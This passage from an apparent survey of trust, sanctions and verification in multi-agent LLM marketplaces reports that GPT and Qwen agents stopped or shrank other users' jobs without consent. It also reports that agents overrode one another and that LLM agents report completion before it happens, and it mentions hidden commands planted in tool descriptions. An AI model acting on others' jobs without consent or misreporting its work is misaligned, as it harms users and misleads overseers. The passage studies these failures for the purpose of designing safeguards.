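Teams produced worse group results than a single agent in all four settings. With the shared budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams.

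GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A ban might therefore have reduced the group's total, although it would have protected the affected users.

Written rules worked at the clinic but only partly in group orders. Clinic agents often offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Instructions that included a ban on these substitutes raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In group orders, house rules against overriding other people's choices or paying too early helped, but agents kept overriding one another.

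In the group orders, a software check that stopped agents from completing an order until they had read all their messages was more effective. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, 73% honoured the user's request with this check, compared with 46% without changes. When only a lead agent could pay, the figure was 47%. Adding a lead did help with the shared budget, where the teams had lacked anyone to set priorities. In the group orders, the main problem seems to have been that agents paid before reading a request, and a lead could make the same mistake.

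### Punishing an agent that can be restarted

Pitt and colleagues' simulation expelled repeat offenders permanently, which assumes that they cannot return under a new name. If an owner can register a new identity at cost c, no sanction on the old identity can hurt by more than c. The condition for compliance becomes

g < p × min(s, c)

Suppose a haulier faces a $100 fine and a 50% chance of detection. The expected penalty is $50, but it falls to $2.50 if the haulier can avoid the fine by buying a new identity for $5 when caught. The owner could also run twenty copies of the agent under different names, so that expelling one would leave nineteen operating.

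A restarted LLM agent has no record of a fine unless someone includes it in the agent's input, and neither do its copies. The status notices in the governance-graph experiment could influence the LLMs that read them, but a real fine would have cost the firms' owners money.

The owner should usually pay the penalty, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions and keeps the profit from a late delivery. A deposit can secure the payment only if it covers all the owner's agents, including copies and restarted ones, so a marketplace would need proof of who owns each agent. Deterring a $40 gain requires a deposit of more than $80 for each open order if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than $4,000 if it is 1%. Small hauliers might not be able to afford the larger deposit, so poor monitoring could shut honest firms out of the market.

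An owner may also have to pay for a fault it did not cause. If an update made a model ignore deadlines, every haulier that used the model could be fined at the same time. They could then seek compensation from the developer under their own contracts, and customers would still receive their money from the deposits. Making the developer pay customers directly would be harder, because someone would first have to show whether the model or the haulier's instructions had caused the delay.

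## Trust and reputation models

A deposit can compensate a customer after a haulier fails to deliver, but the customer's agent still needs to estimate how likely each haulier is to fail before choosing one. In multi-agent research, trust usually means one agent's estimate of the probability that another will do what it agreed to do. Reputation is what other agents report about an agent's past conduct.

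### The beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned past dealings into an estimate with a short formula. If a hotel has had r good dealings and s bad ones, the chance that the next will go well is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A hotel with 8 good dealings and 2 bad ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The model adds the 1 and the 2 because it assumes that, before any evidence arrives, every level of reliability is equally likely. A hotel with no record therefore scores 0.5, and one good dealing raises its score only to 0.67. The model is named after the beta distribution, a curve that also shows how uncertain the estimate is. A hotel with one good and one bad dealing and a hotel with a hundred of each both score 0.5, but the second estimate is far more certain.

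An agent's behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old totals each time a new rating arrives. With a factor of 0.5, the hotel above scores 0.75 if its two bad dealings came first, but 0.37 if they came last. A marketplace can also give more weight to ratings of expensive transactions.

A serious weakness of the formula is that an agent can escape a bad score by registering again under a new name. A hotel with 2 good dealings and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, but it scores 0.5 if it re-registers. The model also assumes that reports are independent. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The sale collapsed only because the buyer became suspicious.

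### Weighing the evidence of others

A traveller's agent that has never used a hotel must rely on witnesses, who may lie when they report, for example, that the hotel is 90% reliable. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposed checking each witness's past reports against the agent's own later experience.

1. The agent looks up other hotels that this witness rated between 80% and 100%, and counts how its own bookings there turned out.
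2. If 9 out of 10 went well, TRAVOS puts the probability that the witness is accurate at about 0.68. If only 3 went well, the probability is almost zero.
3. The agent moves the report towards 50%, which represents no information. The 90% becomes about 77% with the accurate witness and 50% with the inaccurate one.
4. The agent also reduces the number of dealings that the report counts for, so a liar cannot gain influence by claiming thousands of them.

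Simulations with 20 witnesses compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta model that discarded reports far from the average. When half of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's errors were never larger than the beta model's, and they shrank with experience. When all of the witnesses lied, both models did worse than an agent that assumed every provider was 50% reliable. TRAVOS needs repeated contact with the same witnesses, and it assumes that a provider's behaviour never changes.

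Other models looked for evidence beyond individual ratings. ReGreT, which Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra introduced in 2001, also used social relations, so an agent could judge a stranger partly by the group it belonged to. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, reused ReGreT's method of averaging an agent's own ratings and combined the result with three other kinds of evidence:

- rules about roles, for example that government sellers nearly always deliver the agreed quality;
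- reports from witnesses, whom the agent finds through referrals;
- references that the hotel has collected from past customers and presents itself.

FIRE weights each kind of evidence by its reliability. References are useful when nobody else knows a hotel, but the hotel will show only its best ones. In a simulation, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using SPORAS, an earlier model that treated all ratings equally. Part of this advantage came from the simulation's design, in which service got worse with distance, so an agent's own experience was more relevant than a distant customer's. All the agents reported honestly, so the simulation did not test FIRE's resistance to lies.

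### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted agents

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, addressed file-sharing networks, which anyone could join and where many files were fakes. EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves well rated. Because every score then depends on other scores, the network repeats a calculation until the scores settle:

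t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t lists each agent's share of the network's trust, and the shares add up to 1. C is the table of ratings. To rate a partner, an agent subtracts the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then scales its ratings so that they add up to 1. Multiplying by Cᵀ (C with its rows and columns swapped) passes each agent's trust on to the agents it has rated. The list p contains a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, and a is the share of trust they receive in every round, whatever the ratings.

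Suppose agent A is the only pre-trusted agent, and B and C are cheats who praise only each other. A has had no good dealings with either, so EigenTrust assigns A's trust to the pre-trusted agents, meaning A itself. Let a be 0.2, and let each agent start with a third of the trust.

Without p, B and C would pass their trust back and forth and keep two-thirds of the total forever. With p, they keep only 80% of their joint share each round, and A receives the rest. Their share falls from 0.67 to 0.53, then 0.43, and eventually to almost nothing.

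Now suppose B makes one honest sale to A. A has given no other positive ratings, so it passes all its trust to B. The scores settle at 0.20 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.36 for C, which has never made an honest sale. The effect would be smaller if A had other good partners, but a cheat who earns some trust can still pass it on to accomplices.

Kamvar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When 40% of the agents served only fake files and praised one another, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. The cheats did better when some of them served only genuine files and gave the trust they earned to partners who served only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, they got about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each cheat mixed genuine files with fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) also judged that EigenTrust performed poorly against two cooperating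 kinds of cheat.

The method also fails if one of the pre-trusted agents is a cheat, so Kamvar and colleagues advised choosing very few of them. The agents share the work of calculating scores, but someone still has to choose which agents the whole network will trust at the start.

### Testing the models against strategic cheats

From 2006, the AAMAS conference hosted competitions on a shared platform, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed. The agents played art appraisers who bought opinions from one another about paintings outside their expertise. Accurate appraisers attracted more clients. A Southampton team that included designers of TRAVOS and FIRE won the first competition.

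Kerr and Cohen (2009), who proposed a different testbed, wrote that ART was successful as a competition platform but less suited to general experiments. Every agent both bought and sold, so researchers could not easily isolate the effect of a seller's strategy. All transactions had the same price, so no agent could earn a reputation on cheap sales and then cheat on an expensive one.

Most authors had tested their models against sellers that cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, instead built sellers that planned their cheating. Their simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 random cheats and 250 strategic ones. Buyers paid first and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. In the models that used witnesses, every buyer shared honest reports with every other, which is better information than a real market would provide.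 The strategies were:

- **Re-entry**: cheat for a while, abandon the account and open another.
- **Reputation lag**: behave honestly for 45 days, cheat for 15 while the bad reports are still on their way, then open a new account.
- **Value imbalance**: deliver on small sales and cheat on large ones.
- **Proliferation**: offer the same goods through many accounts, which crowds out rivals even if the seller cheats nobody.

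The table gives the average profit of a seller using each strategy, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit. In Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own system, a seller must pledge trust units in proportion to the value of a sale and loses them if it cheats.

| Strategy | Beta model | TRAVOS | Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Re-entry | 229% | 310% | 292% |
| Reputation lag | 59% | 74% | 101% |
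| Value imbalance | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Proliferation | 307% | 318% | 521% |
| All except proliferation, at once | 288% | 613% | 578% |

TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta model against most of these strategies. Buyers using TRAVOS were slow to trust witnesses, even though all the witnesses were telling the truth, and they ignored other buyers' warnings once they had enough experience of their own. The protection against lying witnesses therefore made buyers slower to notice when a seller had changed.

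Sellers did not need to know which trust model the market used, because they could try every strategy in parallel through separate accounts. The accounts that buyers avoided stood idle. Strategic cheats made up a third of the sellers, a high proportion that the researchers did not vary. But the researchers did not tune the attacks either, so a determined cheat might have earned more.

### Cheap names and the record of eBay

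Most of these strategies depend on opening new accounts. Researchers also call shedding a bad record this way "whitewashing" (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses the practice. If anyone can change names for free, a community can protect itself by distrusting all newcomers until they have proved themselves, but this also penalises honest newcomers.

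The beta formula can illustrate how distrust of newcomers hurts honest ones. Suppose a marketplace treats every newcomer as if it had eight extra bad dealings, so that it starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The hotel with 2 good dealings and 8 bad ones now scores 0.15 and gains nothing from a new name. But an honest newcomer needs eight good dealings in a row to reach 0.5, and few travellers may be willing to deal with it. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted intermediary could instead give each person a single pseudonym that they could not replace.

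An owner can also use many identities at once and have them vouch for one another. In 2002 John Douceur named this the Sybil attack. He showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources. EigenTrust was vulnerable because it sent 10% of downloads to agents with no reputation, to give newcomers a chance, and one attacker could fill that group with thousands of new identities. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each newcomer read distorted text in an image, a test that today's AI models can pass.

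eBay's ratings worked better than this theory might suggest. Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser found that about half of buyers left a rating and that 99% of those ratings were positive. Even so, in a later experiment by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, a seller of vintage postcards earned about 8% more through an established account than through new accounts opened for the study. Buyers therefore paid newcomers less because they lacked a record, much as Friedman and Resnick had predicted. Some buyers left praise out of fear, because sellers could retaliate against critics until eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings in 2008.

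The eBay formula was cruder than the beta model, since it mostly added up good and bad ratings. But eBay also had an owner that could close accounts, refund buyers and demand payment details, so it is hard to tell how much of the honesty on the site came from the ratings.

### ERC-8004: ratings on a public ledger

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a single operator. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. One registry gives agents identities, another stores ratings, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of their work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

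| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
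| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can bypass this by opening a second account. Ratings have no common scale. Some reviewers enter marks out of 5 or 100, while others enter yes or no, or an agent's revenue in dollars. A plain average of such numbers is easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more rating of 100 would lift the typical agent's average above 90.

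To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers with a common source. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people might receive their first funds from the same currency exchange. However, the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long series of agents, which looks automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers had submitted all 29,444 ratings.

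The designers of ERC-8004 warn about Sybils in the specification and expect outside services to filter the ratings, so that buyers do not rely on the raw average. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected layer of reputations for reviewers did not yet exist. The registry for independent checks was not in use on the three blockchains either, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out because it was unused.

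The study did not establish whether false ratings had cost anyone money. The sums were small so far. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70. But *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer risks by relying on it. An agent that pays any seller rated above 90 could lose $10,000 because of a rating that cost a fraction of a cent.

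### What a rating refers to when the agent can change

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay attached to the token's number. A cheat can therefore buy an identity with good ratings instead of starting with an unrated one. The owner can also replace the file that describes the agent.

An LLM agent can change as much without a sale. Its owner can switch to a cheaper model, rewrite the prompt or remove a tool overnight, and the address stays the same. Suppose a hotel's agent has 80 good dealings and no bad ones, and then moves to a model that mishandles half of its bookings. After ten more dealings, its beta score falls only from 0.99 to 0.93. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score would fall from 0.92 to about 0.65. But even a perfect agent could then never score above 0.92, because the formula would never count more than about ten dealings' worth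 of evidence.

A registry could rate each exact combination of model, prompt and tools. Every update would then count as a new agent with no ratings, so an owner who fixed a fault would lose the agent's good record. A dishonest owner could also escape a bad record by making a trivial edit.

Liu proposes attaching reputation to the person or company behind the agents, because agents are short-lived and replaceable. Travellers similarly judge a hotel by its name although its receptionists change. American statutes on electronic transactions already attribute an automated agent's acts to the person who uses it, as does a United Nations model law of 2024. The owner's record is an imperfect guide to a new model, but the owner has a reason to test the model first, because its failures could damage that record.

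Buyers could consider an agent's model as well as its owner's record. FIRE's rules about roles could be adapted to models, so that if agents running one model began to miss deadlines, buyers could lower their trust estimates for every agent that used it. Buyers would first need a reliable way to learn which model an agent was running.

### When the witnesses share a model

The beta model and TRAVOS add up reports from different witnesses as if they were independent evidence, which is doubtful when the witnesses run on the same LLM. In Microsoft's simulated market, fake awards and hidden commands worked on some models but not others. If a misleading description fools one traveller's agent, it will probably fool others that use the same model.

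Suppose eleven agents rate a hotel, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it. The majority will be wrong about 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same errors. Even a correlation of 0.5 between any two ratings makes a hundred ratings worth only about as much as two independent ones.

The older defences against bad witnesses could make this worse. A filter that discards unusual reports would discard the report from the one agent on a different model that had noticed the problem. TRAVOS compares witnesses' reports with the buyer's own experience, but a buyer's agent on the same model as the witnesses may misjudge its own dealings in the same way and conclude that the witnesses are accurate.

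This problem affects hard facts less than opinions. The model that wrote a review might influence whether a room is described as "good value", but not whether the room existed. A marketplace could therefore give more weight to cancelled bookings and refunds than to opinions. It could also record each reviewer's model so that it can count similar reviewers together.

### Deposits, legal identity and audited histories

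Kerr and Cohen's results partly support the use of deposits. Trunits worked like a deposit, and because the amount pledged rose with the value of the sale, it made both random cheating and value imbalance (honesty on small sales, cheating on large ones) unprofitable. It failed against re-entry, where a cheater returns under a new identity, because new sellers received their first units free. Requiring newcomers to pay for their own deposits would close that gap but keep out honest sellers with little money. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers put up a stake, which they lose after a successful dispute. Both arrangements need someone to decide disputes.

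Douceur's result and Friedman and Resnick's analysis support the case for legal identity because both point to the need for an authority that limits how many names a person can hold. Digital signatures alone do not limit the number of names, since one owner can hold thousands of keys. Legal identity would make re-entry and proliferation harder, but a cheat could still register several companies. It would not stop value imbalance, which needs only one account, or a seller who cheats everyone just before leaving the market. A victim could sue a named owner, but Jøsang and Ismail note that legal action often costs more than the contract was worth.

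Audited histories would prevent an agent from inventing dealings or showing only the good ones, as it can with FIRE's references. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This would exclude reviewers who had never dealt with the agent, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, less a small fee. Even perfect records would not be enough to prevent cheating. In Kerr and Cohen's market, every review was true and buyers could see all of them, yet sellers who combined several strategies earned almost three times as much as honest ones under the beta model and six times as much under TRAVOS.

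## Verification: checking that agents do what they said

Ratings, fines and deposits all depend on someone establishing what an agent promised and whether it kept its word. Suppose a hotel's agent says a room is free, and the traveller arrives to find the hotel full. The agent may have lied, made a mistake, or lost the room to another guest after it answered. FIPA's definition of `inform` distinguishes a lie from a mistake, but nobody outside the hotel can tell which happened.

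### Why outsiders cannot police beliefs

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) explains why nobody could check FIPA's rule that an agent may `inform` another only of what it believes.

1. The definition constrains the sender. The hotel's agent uses `inform` correctly if it believes that the room is free.
2. Such a constraint is a specification, so checking the agent means proving that its program meets the specification.
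3. FIPA wrote its specifications in logics of belief and intention.
4. Nobody knew how to work out which beliefs and intentions an arbitrary program has.
5. Nobody could therefore prove that such a program meets the specification.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose the hotel's program has a variable called `rooms_free`, set to 3. The variable alone doesn't show that the program believes three rooms are free, because the program might never use it, or might subtract two rooms for regular guests before answering. Another hotel's program might store no such number and search its bookings each time someone asks. Unless a rule connects beliefs to program states, the hotel and a guest can disagree about whether any message is sincere, and neither can prove their case.

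Wooldridge proposed a small language that replaces belief with knowledge, a concept computer scientists had already defined for any program. An agent's local state is its memory and its current position in its code. Agent i knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which i's local state is the same as now.

For example, suppose the hotel's program reports a free room only when its count of unsold rooms is above zero, and no other program can sell rooms. A room is then free whenever the program sends that message, so the program knows that a room is free. If a booking website can also sell the hotel's rooms, the count might be above zero when the hotel is full. The program then doesn't know that a room is free, even when one is.

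With this definition, a verifier can translate all the programs into one logical formula and try to prove that each sender knows what it asserts. This removes the obstacle in the fourth step, but the verifier needs the code of every program, including the booking website's. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, calls a language's definitions verifiable if an independent observer can determine whether agents conform to them, but in an open system that observer doesn't have the code.

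### What each kind of check needs

In *Verification and Compliance Testing*, Guerin and Pitt (2003) explain how the kinds of verification that are possible depend on the information available. Alberti summarises their three kinds in *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*. The table applies them to the hotel booking.

| Aim | When | Access needed | Example |
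|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that an agent will always comply | Before it runs | The agent's code, or an accurate model of it | The hotel's agent never confirms a room it has not reserved |
| Check an agent's conduct | While it runs | The rules, and a record of messages and events | The hotel sent its confirmation within an hour of payment |
| Prove a property of a protocol | Before anyone uses it | The protocol | No permitted sequence of messages ends with a charge but no confirmation |

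A proof about an agent covers everything it might do, but only until its owner changes the program. Observing an agent can be done without access to its code, but it shows only what the agent has done so far. A proof about a protocol doesn't require access to the agents' code either, but it assumes that they follow the protocol.

Alberti's system, SCIFF, checks conduct by turning rules into expectations. For example, if a hotel must confirm each payment within an hour, the software creates an expectation of a confirmation when a payment appears in the record. It marks the expectation as fulfilled if the confirmation arrives in time and as violated if it does not. The rule needs a deadline because, without one, the hotel could always still confirm later, so no record could show a breach.

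An extension of SCIFF checks protocols by generating histories in which every agent complies. Alberti applied it to the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two computers use to prove their identities to each other. In 1995, seventeen years after the protocol was published, Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest user could use one person's login to impersonate that person to someone else. The attack works even if both victims follow every rule, because the flaw is in the protocol itself, so protocols are worth checking as well as agents' conduct.

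An agent can also check an interaction itself before joining. Osman (2008), in *Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions*, argues that agents in open systems constantly encounter new interactions and cannot ask their users about each one, so they should decide for themselves whether a particular interaction with a particular group of agents is suitable.

### Promises instead of beliefs

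The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that a standard is useless if nobody can test whether agents comply with it. He proposed defining messages by the public promises they create, which he called social commitments. These commitments bind an agent whatever its private intentions, just as a person who wins an auction owes the price even if they never meant to buy.

The usual notation, C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), means that the debtor promises the creditor that it will bring about the result if the condition becomes true. A seller who offers a lamp for $40 creates C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered). Suppose the offer is open until Tuesday and the seller must deliver by Friday.

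| Event | Commitment | What the seller owes |
|---|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer | C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered) | Nothing yet |
| The buyer pays on Monday | C(seller, buyer, true, delivered) | Delivery by Friday |
| The lamp arrives on Thursday | Fulfilled | Nothing |
| Or Friday ends without a delivery | Breached | Whatever the market's rules require, such as a refund |

If the buyer never pays, the offer lapses and nobody has broken a promise. If the seller delivers before payment, it has fulfilled its commitment early. The buyer then owes the money only if it has also made a promise, such as C(buyer, seller, delivered, paid). With just these two promises, each side could wait forever for the other to act first without breaking a promise. One side has to make an unconditional promise, or both have to use an intermediary that holds the money until the lamp arrives.

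*Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008) lists further operations on commitments. The buyer can release the seller from the promise or assign the delivery to a friend. The seller can delegate the delivery to a wholesaler or cancel it, though a promise the seller could cancel without penalty would be worth little. The paper also describes an older notation, C(x, y, G, p), in which debtor x promises creditor y the result p, and a group G settles disputes between them over it.

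In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh define a protocol by how each message changes the agents' commitments to each other. This gives agents more freedom than a fixed conversation pattern. For example, a seller that trusts a regular customer can deliver before payment, which a fixed pattern putting payment first would not allow.

In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh (1999) developed a way to test whether an agent follows a commitment protocol without knowing the agent's design. They wrote the protocol in temporal logic, which can express that one event must follow another.

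Artikis and Pitt doubt that commitments are enough to specify a whole protocol. In an auction, for example, the rules must also determine who has the power to make a valid bid or declare an item sold. Otherwise any agent could announce "sold" and appear to bind others. Artikis and Pitt also found that the published commitment protocols included no procedure for handling a breach.

Singh's approach lets a verifier check a commitment without knowing what an agent believes or intends, but someone still has to observe the result. A bank can confirm that the buyer paid, and a courier can record that a parcel arrived, but the courier's record does not show whether the lamp was broken. For a promise such as "a quiet room", the two sides would first have to agree on a test, perhaps a limit in decibels.

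### BSPL: a protocol defined by its information

The two sides may also disagree about what happened because their messages crossed. Suppose the buyer accepts the offer just as the seller withdraws it. The buyer's records show a sale, the seller's show a withdrawn offer, and both are accurate. In 2011 Singh introduced a language that can detect such conflicts in advance, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). A purchase with three messages might look like this:

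```
Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out price, out decision

  Buyer  -> Seller: request [out ID, out item]
  Seller -> Buyer:  quote   [in ID, in item, out price]
  Buyer  -> Seller: answer  [in ID, in item, in price, out decision]
}
```

The word `out` means the sender supplies a new value, and `in` means the sender must already know the value from an earlier message. For example, the buyer might send a request with the ID 17 and the item "lamp". The seller now knows both values, so it can send a quote that repeats them and adds a price of $40. The buyer then repeats all three values and adds the decision "yes".

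Although no line specifies the order of the messages, the quote comes second because the seller cannot know the ID or the item until the request arrives. The word `key` means that each ID identifies one purchase, in which every parameter has only one value. The seller therefore cannot send a second quote, of $45, for purchase 17. Each agent can apply these rules using only its own record of messages, so no central server has to monitor the conversation.

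A program can prove two useful properties from this text before anyone builds an agent:

- **Safety**: no parameter can ever receive two conflicting values. Here, only one message supplies each value.
- **Liveness**: the purchase can always reach an end, with a value for every parameter, provided that the agents keep sending the messages they can send and the network delivers them.

Suppose a designer then lets the seller withdraw its offer:

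```
  Seller -> Buyer:  withdraw [in ID, in item, in price, out decision]
```

Both sides can now supply the decision, so the buyer might record "yes" while the seller records "withdrawn". The proof of safety fails, and the designer learns of the problem before it costs anyone money. One repair is to let the seller request a withdrawal but leave the final decision to the buyer.

These proofs do not establish that the seller has a lamp or will send it. The designer can address this by combining the two methods, so that the answer "yes" creates a commitment to deliver. Liu describes recent work that adds commitments to information-based protocols in this way.

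### Model checking and its limits

Many of these proofs rely on model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. Model checking can find faults that testers would almost never trigger, such as one that appears only when three messages arrive in an unusual order.

The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in 10 states, two agents have up to 100 combined states and ten agents have up to ten billion. Artikis and Pitt report that the tools for planning and checking commitments could become inefficient in large open systems. These tools also required a complete list of possible values in advance, such as every claim an agent might make. A related tool, which checked whether the norms of an electronic institution were consistent, took exponentially longer as variables were added.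 None of the approaches Artikis and Pitt reviewed had been shown to provide its full range of checks and advice in a large system while the system was running.

During the 2000s, researchers also designed programming languages in which an agent's beliefs, goals and plans are explicit parts of its code. A model checker can then inspect the beliefs directly, which avoids Wooldridge's problem. But this works only if the agents are written in a suitable language and their owners provide the code, so it suits a closed deployment much better than an open one.

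An LLM has too many possible inputs for a model checker to explore. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages. Model checkers can still help if they leave out the LLM's inner workings and assume it might send any permitted message at any time. A proof based on that assumption holds for every LLM, provided other software blocks the messages the protocol forbids. Some TraceFix runs got stuck because its monitor did not block out-of-order steps.

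Payment protocols are good candidates for such proofs because mistakes cost money and the protocols are much simpler than the agents that use them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) uses Tamarin, a program that proves security properties of protocols. Tamarin reasons about general patterns of messages instead of listing every state, so it can cover an unlimited number of purchases, but it sometimes runs forever without producing an answer.

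The researchers take each property from the protocol's official documents and model only the roles, messages and assumptions relevant to it. When they strengthen a model, they also check that an ordinary payment can still go through. Without this check, a protocol that blocked all payments would pass every test for unauthorised payments. Tamarin checks only the properties people give it, so dangers nobody thought of remain unchecked.

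### What a signed card proves

The owner of an A2A agent, such as a hotel, can sign the agent's Agent Card by computing a signature from the card's text and a private key. A client with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed the card and that nobody has changed the text since. If the client also has good evidence that the key belongs to the hotel, it can conclude that the hotel published the card.

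The signature protects the traveller's agent from someone who copies the hotel's card and replaces the address with their own. It does not show that the hotel's agent can book rooms correctly or will be honest. A fraudulent firm can put a valid signature on a false list of skills. The signature also covers only the card, so it stays valid even if the hotel changes the program behind the address.

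Signed tool manifests, which list what a tool server offers, have the same limits. A signature can prevent a third party from adding a hidden command to a tool's description, but it cannot prevent the publisher from writing one. A signature on downloadable software is stronger because it can cover the code as well as the description. Users then know they are running the program the publisher released, and experts can examine that program. For a tool on someone else's server, users have to trust the owner about which program is running.

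Signatures still help after something goes wrong. If the hotel's signed card promised free cancellation, it cannot easily deny having published the promise. A court or marketplace can hold the hotel to it, much as with a public commitment.

### A2A v1.0 and conformance testing

Wooldridge called it trivial to test whether messages have the right format. This is true for a single message and a fixed standard, but formats change. Ghumare describes how version 1.0 of A2A broke compatibility with earlier versions:

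| | Earlier versions | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Type of content | A label called `kind` | The name of the field, such as `text` or `url` |
| The agent's address | One address | An ordered list, with one entry for each way to connect |

These changes barely change what the messages are for, but they can stop two agents from working together. An old client that waits for a task to be `completed` will not recognise the new name for that state, so it may keep waiting for a booking that already exists, or give up and book a second room.

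The project's official software libraries can handle both versions, but they were not all released together. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the standard was final. The project now maintains libraries in six languages and a testing kit. The standard also defines three ways to connect and requires them to work equivalently, so developers have more to test.

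A conformance test can check behaviour as well as format. For example, it can send a message to a task that has ended and confirm that the agent refuses the message. But it cannot establish that a report of "completed" is true, because it has no access to the hotel's reservations. It also covers only the cases written into it. An LLM agent that handles a hundred test requests correctly may misread the next one because a traveller phrased it differently.

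### Checking results while agents work

LLM agents often report success too early. *Task-State Governance* (2026) attributes this to agents mistaking an announcement of completion for a real change in the world. Its system, for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, never lets an agent certify its own work. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots instead.

Suppose the traveller asks an agent to move a booking from 10 March to 11 March. The verifier first looks for evidence that the agent made the change. A page showing 11 March is not enough, because it might have shown that date all along. The verifier then checks that protected details, such as the guest's name and the room type, have not changed. It shares no prompts or reasoning with the agent, so the agent's mistaken account of what it did cannot affect the check.

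The verifier can check only details that someone has listed and that appear on the screen. It would miss an extra charge on a page that nobody told it to check. If it runs on the same LLM as the agent, it may also misread the screen in the same way. In an open system, whoever runs the hotel's website controls what the screen shows, and if they are dishonest, they can display a confirmation for a room that does not exist. The traveller therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a bank record of the payment or a reply from the hotel's front desk.

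### Commitments between LLM agents

Liu proposes a protocol that applies social commitments to LLM agents with different owners. Each owner keeps a ledger that agents can add to but not rewrite. The commitments on both ledgers determine what the parties have agreed, regardless of which messages arrived. Routine updates don't have to wait for the other side, but both sides must sign any decision that changes the agreement. For example, if a seller later denied promising delivery, the buyer could produce the seller's signature.

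This design suits short-lived LLM agents, because a new agent can read the ledger and take over its predecessor's promises. But Liu has a working version only for agents that serve the same person, so nobody has yet shown that the ledgers would settle disputes between owners.

Liu tested a related problem, whether an LLM accepts a false claim from another agent. The experiment gave one leading model 53 questions in 1,908 trials. When the model saw the false claim before recording its own answer, it adopted the claim in 4.2% of cases if it could fully check it and in 54.2% if it could not. When the model could not check the claim but had to record its own answer before seeing it, the rate was 31.6%.

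Liu calls all these results exploratory because the experiment failed a planned check on how many times the model used its tools. The prompts also differed in length, which may explain part of the gap between 54.2% and 31.6%. The effect of checking is so large that it probably would not disappear entirely in a repeat. However, the experiment measured whether a model accepts false answers, not whether agents keep promises that both sides have signed.

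Liu also reports that others are connecting commitment protocols to A2A. A completed booking could then create the commitment C(traveller, hotel, stayed, paid), which would stay on record after the task closed.

### Would access to an agent's reasoning help?

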